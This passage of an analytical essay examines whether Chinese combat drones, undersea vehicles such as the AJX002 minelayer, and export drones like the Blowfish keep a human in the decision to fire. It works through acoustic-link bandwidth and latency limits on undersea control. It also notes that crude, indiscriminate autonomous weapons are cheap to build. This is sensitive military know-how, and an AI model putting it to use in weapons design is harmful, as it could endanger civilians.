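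### What Chinese sources say about permission to fire

Newdick reports that Feihong, the state-owned company that makes the FH-97A, claims the aircraft can run a "target-detection and engagement sequence" by itself after a person gives permission.

Whether a person is in the loop depends on what the operator authorizes. A person is in the loop if the drone finds a particular aircraft and the operator then approves an attack on it. But Feihong's sequence includes detecting the target, and the authorization apparently comes before the sequence begins. On that reading, the operator permits the drone to hunt in a certain area, and the drone then selects and attacks targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon, much like a swarm with group approval. The order of the words is weak evidence for this reading, because the claim reaches English readers as a paraphrase of a company's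 description. But since Feihong's claim would be true on either reading, it should not be treated as a promise that a person will approve each target.

There is some evidence of how the GJ-11 is operated in practice. Two of the air force's first group of female drone operators hit the target with the first round in the GJ-11's first live strike, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). People therefore operated China's best-known stealth drone in its most heavily publicized attack. However, the operators presumably knew their target in advance, so we can learn little from the exercise about who would pick out a target among civilian vehicles.

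In Xinhua's *Airshow China highlights advances in PLA Navy's carrier-based aviation capabilities* (2026), the expert Yin Dawei calls teaming with crewed aircraft an effective way to address the current challenges of applying AI to military operations. This practical reason to keep a crew involved becomes weaker as AI improves, as does the *PLA Daily* writers' concern about malfunctions.

TWZ asserts that China appears to have "far fewer qualms" than the United States about letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but offers no evidence for this. In 2020, Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove people from decisions. The new jets do not change that finding, because although China has gone from exploring how drones and crewed aircraft could work together to flying them together, its best-documented attack with an uncrewed jet had human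 operators.

### Why the sea is the harder case

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves, especially at high frequencies. A 100-megahertz signal, in the FM broadcast band, falls to less than 1/20,000 of its strength by a depth of 25 centimeters. A 20-kilohertz signal, suitable for sending orders to submarines, weakens by the same amount over 18 meters.

The low frequencies that get through seawater carry very little data, and transmitting them requires antennas too large for an undersea vehicle, though a navy can build them on land. Headquarters might be able to send "stop" to a vehicle near the surface, but the vehicle could not answer or send a picture. An officer could therefore cancel an attack but could not find out what the target was. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) concludes that these limits make human control of a distant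 uncrewed submarine extremely difficult, if not impossible.

Sound travels much farther through water than radio does, but at only about 1,500 meters a second. If the operator is on a ship 30 kilometers away, a question from the vehicle takes 20 seconds to arrive and the answer takes another 20. In those 40 seconds, a target moving at 20 knots covers about 400 meters, which a homing torpedo could probably correct for.

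The larger problem is that sound also carries little data. Suppose the link manages 500 bits a second and the vehicle wants to send a sonar image of 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits:

400,000 / 500 = 800 seconds

Including travel time in both directions, the answer arrives after 14 minutes, when the target has moved more than eight kilometers. The vehicle could send the words "destroyer, 90 percent" in under a second, but the operator would then approve the software's label without seeing what it was based on. Sending a message by sound may also reveal the vehicle's position to an enemy.

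A cable would solve these problems over short distances, and submarines already steer some torpedoes by wire. But a cable would not work for a vehicle that travels a thousand kilometers from its base.

### Four ways to command an undersea vehicle

Suppose a Chinese vehicle is waiting underwater outside a Taiwanese port when a large ship comes out. Its designers had four main options.

One option is to leave the undersea vehicle unarmed. It records a ship's noise and reports it later, and a person then decides whether to send an aircraft or a submarine. This keeps a human in the loop, but the ship may be gone by the time the report arrives.

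The vehicle can surface to get instructions from its operator, raising an antenna above the water and sending its data by satellite. Rising from 60 meters at half a meter a second takes two minutes, during which a ship at 20 knots covers more than a kilometer. The operator can then see a proper picture. But radar may detect the antenna, and if an enemy jams the satellite link, the vehicle is in the same position as a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

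An officer might fix an undersea vehicle's orders before launch, such as telling it to lay mines at certain coordinates on a certain night. The officer has then chosen the place and time, but not the ships that will hit the mines. An order to destroy a particular pier is different because the officer has chosen the target.

One option is to let the undersea vehicle choose its own target. It compares a ship's noise with stored recordings, classifies the ship as a warship and fires a torpedo, without anyone approving the attack or supervising it with the ability to stop it. Software might distinguish a destroyer from a fishing boat quite reliably, but it would be less reliable at telling whether a ferry was carrying soldiers or families.

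### Which option China seems to prefer

China's undersea vehicles have grown quickly in size. Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* compares the five-meter HSU001, which China unveiled in 2019, with at least two 45-meter craft now in sea trials in the South China Sea. The PLA has publicly shown vehicles of intermediate size. Domino Theory's *Are China's New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare* counted two HSU100s and four AJX002s at the 2025 parade.

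The clearest evidence about command comes from the AJX002, which the official commentary described as a minelaying system. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* estimates that it is about 20 meters long and can travel around 1,000 nautical miles, perhaps much farther. Its only visible sensor is a small sonar for avoiding obstacles, so it does not seem able to hunt ships. A small dome on its back is probably an antenna that works only at the surface. It cannot hover, and Naval News estimates its turning circle at hundreds of meters.

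The AJX002's design fits orders fixed before launch, because the vehicle carries its mines to a chosen place and leaves them there. Naval News calls the mine itself "the intelligent weapon" and suggests that it may release a torpedo or a rocket when a ship passes. The AJX002 therefore combines two of the options, because an officer chooses where to put the mines and each mine then controls when it attacks.

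Naval mines that detonate by themselves meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, although navies have used them for more than a century and governments usually deal with them separately. Unless the navy can switch it off remotely, such a mine falls between China's 2022 categories, as the hypothetical swarm does after jamming.

The HSU100's design is a less clear indication than the AJX002's of whether a human would control its attacks. It is slightly larger than the AJX002, with a sonar array along its side and masts that were raised for the parade. The sonar would let it find ships or submarines, and a mast could let it communicate near the surface. It could work as an unarmed scout or as an armed vehicle that surfaces to request permission to attack, but neither the sonar nor the masts would prevent it from attacking without permission.

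Other Chinese undersea vehicles may be better suited to attacks. Naval News describes a shorter, wider vehicle seen under a cover on a Chinese road and says it most likely carries torpedoes. Covert Shores expects China to arm its large vehicles far sooner than its competitors, because technical, ethical and legal debates constrain Western programs. Both judgments are plausible, but the first is inferred from the shape of a covered vehicle and the second is a forecast. Even if a vehicle has torpedoes, that does not show whether it would surface to get permission before firing them.

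The evidence therefore favors fixed orders for minelaying but is inconclusive for torpedoes. China may not have a single preference, since a navy could reasonably use unarmed scouts in peacetime, minelayers in a blockade and armed hunters only in a major war. Minelaying is the easiest armed mission to automate, because the vehicle only has to navigate. In 2020 Kania thought AI for detecting targets and supporting a submarine's crew was more feasible in the near term than a fully autonomous submarine. Because minelayers don't have to recognize an enemy, China has been able to build large uncrewed vehicles without first solving that problem.

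### Drones for export

China may also sell autonomous weapons that the PLA does not use. In November 2019, US defense secretary Mark Esper said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) reports that no senior Pentagon official had made this charge before.

Esper did not name a product. FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* says it was unclear which drone he meant, but Defense One, Kania and others pointed to the Blowfish, a small helicopter drone made by Ziyan. According to Air & Cosmos International's *Ziyan's UAV Blowfish A3*, the A3 model weighs 38 kilograms and can carry 15 kilograms of weapons. In Global Village Space's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, a report from AFP, Ziyan representative Wu Xiaozhen says the company can add a machine gun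 or "whatever the customer wants".

Ziyan's advertising said that the A3 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". This could mean that the drone finds and chooses people to shoot, or that it automatically flies to coordinates a customer has entered and fires there, which would leave the choice of target to a person. The swarming abilities that Ziyan claims do not require the drones to select targets. UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* quotes the company as saying that up to ten helicopters can form a swarm autonomously, and Army Recognition reports that they can stay in formation without a signal from the ground.

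The evidence that the Blowfish was sold is better than the evidence of autonomous killing, but it still comes from the seller. Wu named Abu Dhabi as a customer and said that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks, and a Ziyan spokesperson said in 2019 that the drone should be starting its deployment with Emirati forces. In April 2020 Kania could say only that Esper appeared to have had Ziyan in mind. Confirming that a Blowfish can select and attack targets by itself would take something like a buyer's manual, an independent test or a drone recovered from a battlefield.

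Breaking Defense noticed that Esper stressed the word "advertised" and took this as a sign of some skepticism. But it also pointed out that a crude autonomous weapon is easier to build than a discriminating one. Software that fires at anything roughly the size and temperature of a person does not have to tell a farmer from a soldier, and a drone that fires without human approval does not need a secure, long-range radio link. The least discriminating weapons would therefore be among the cheapest to make, and could appeal to a buyer who cares little about civilian deaths.

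Esper also said that China was preparing to export stealth drones. Zhao (2026) reported in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* that a state-owned manufacturer planned to bring full-scale examples of its CH-7, a high-altitude combat drone, to Zhuhai in 2026. Zhao describes the show as a place to see export models in particular, so the company may well be looking for foreign customers, though the display would not show that it had found any.

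China's proposed treaty might do little about such sales. If it closely followed the protocol on blinding lasers, it would ban transfers as well as use, but the ban would cover a drone like the Blowfish only if the drone had all five traits on China's list.
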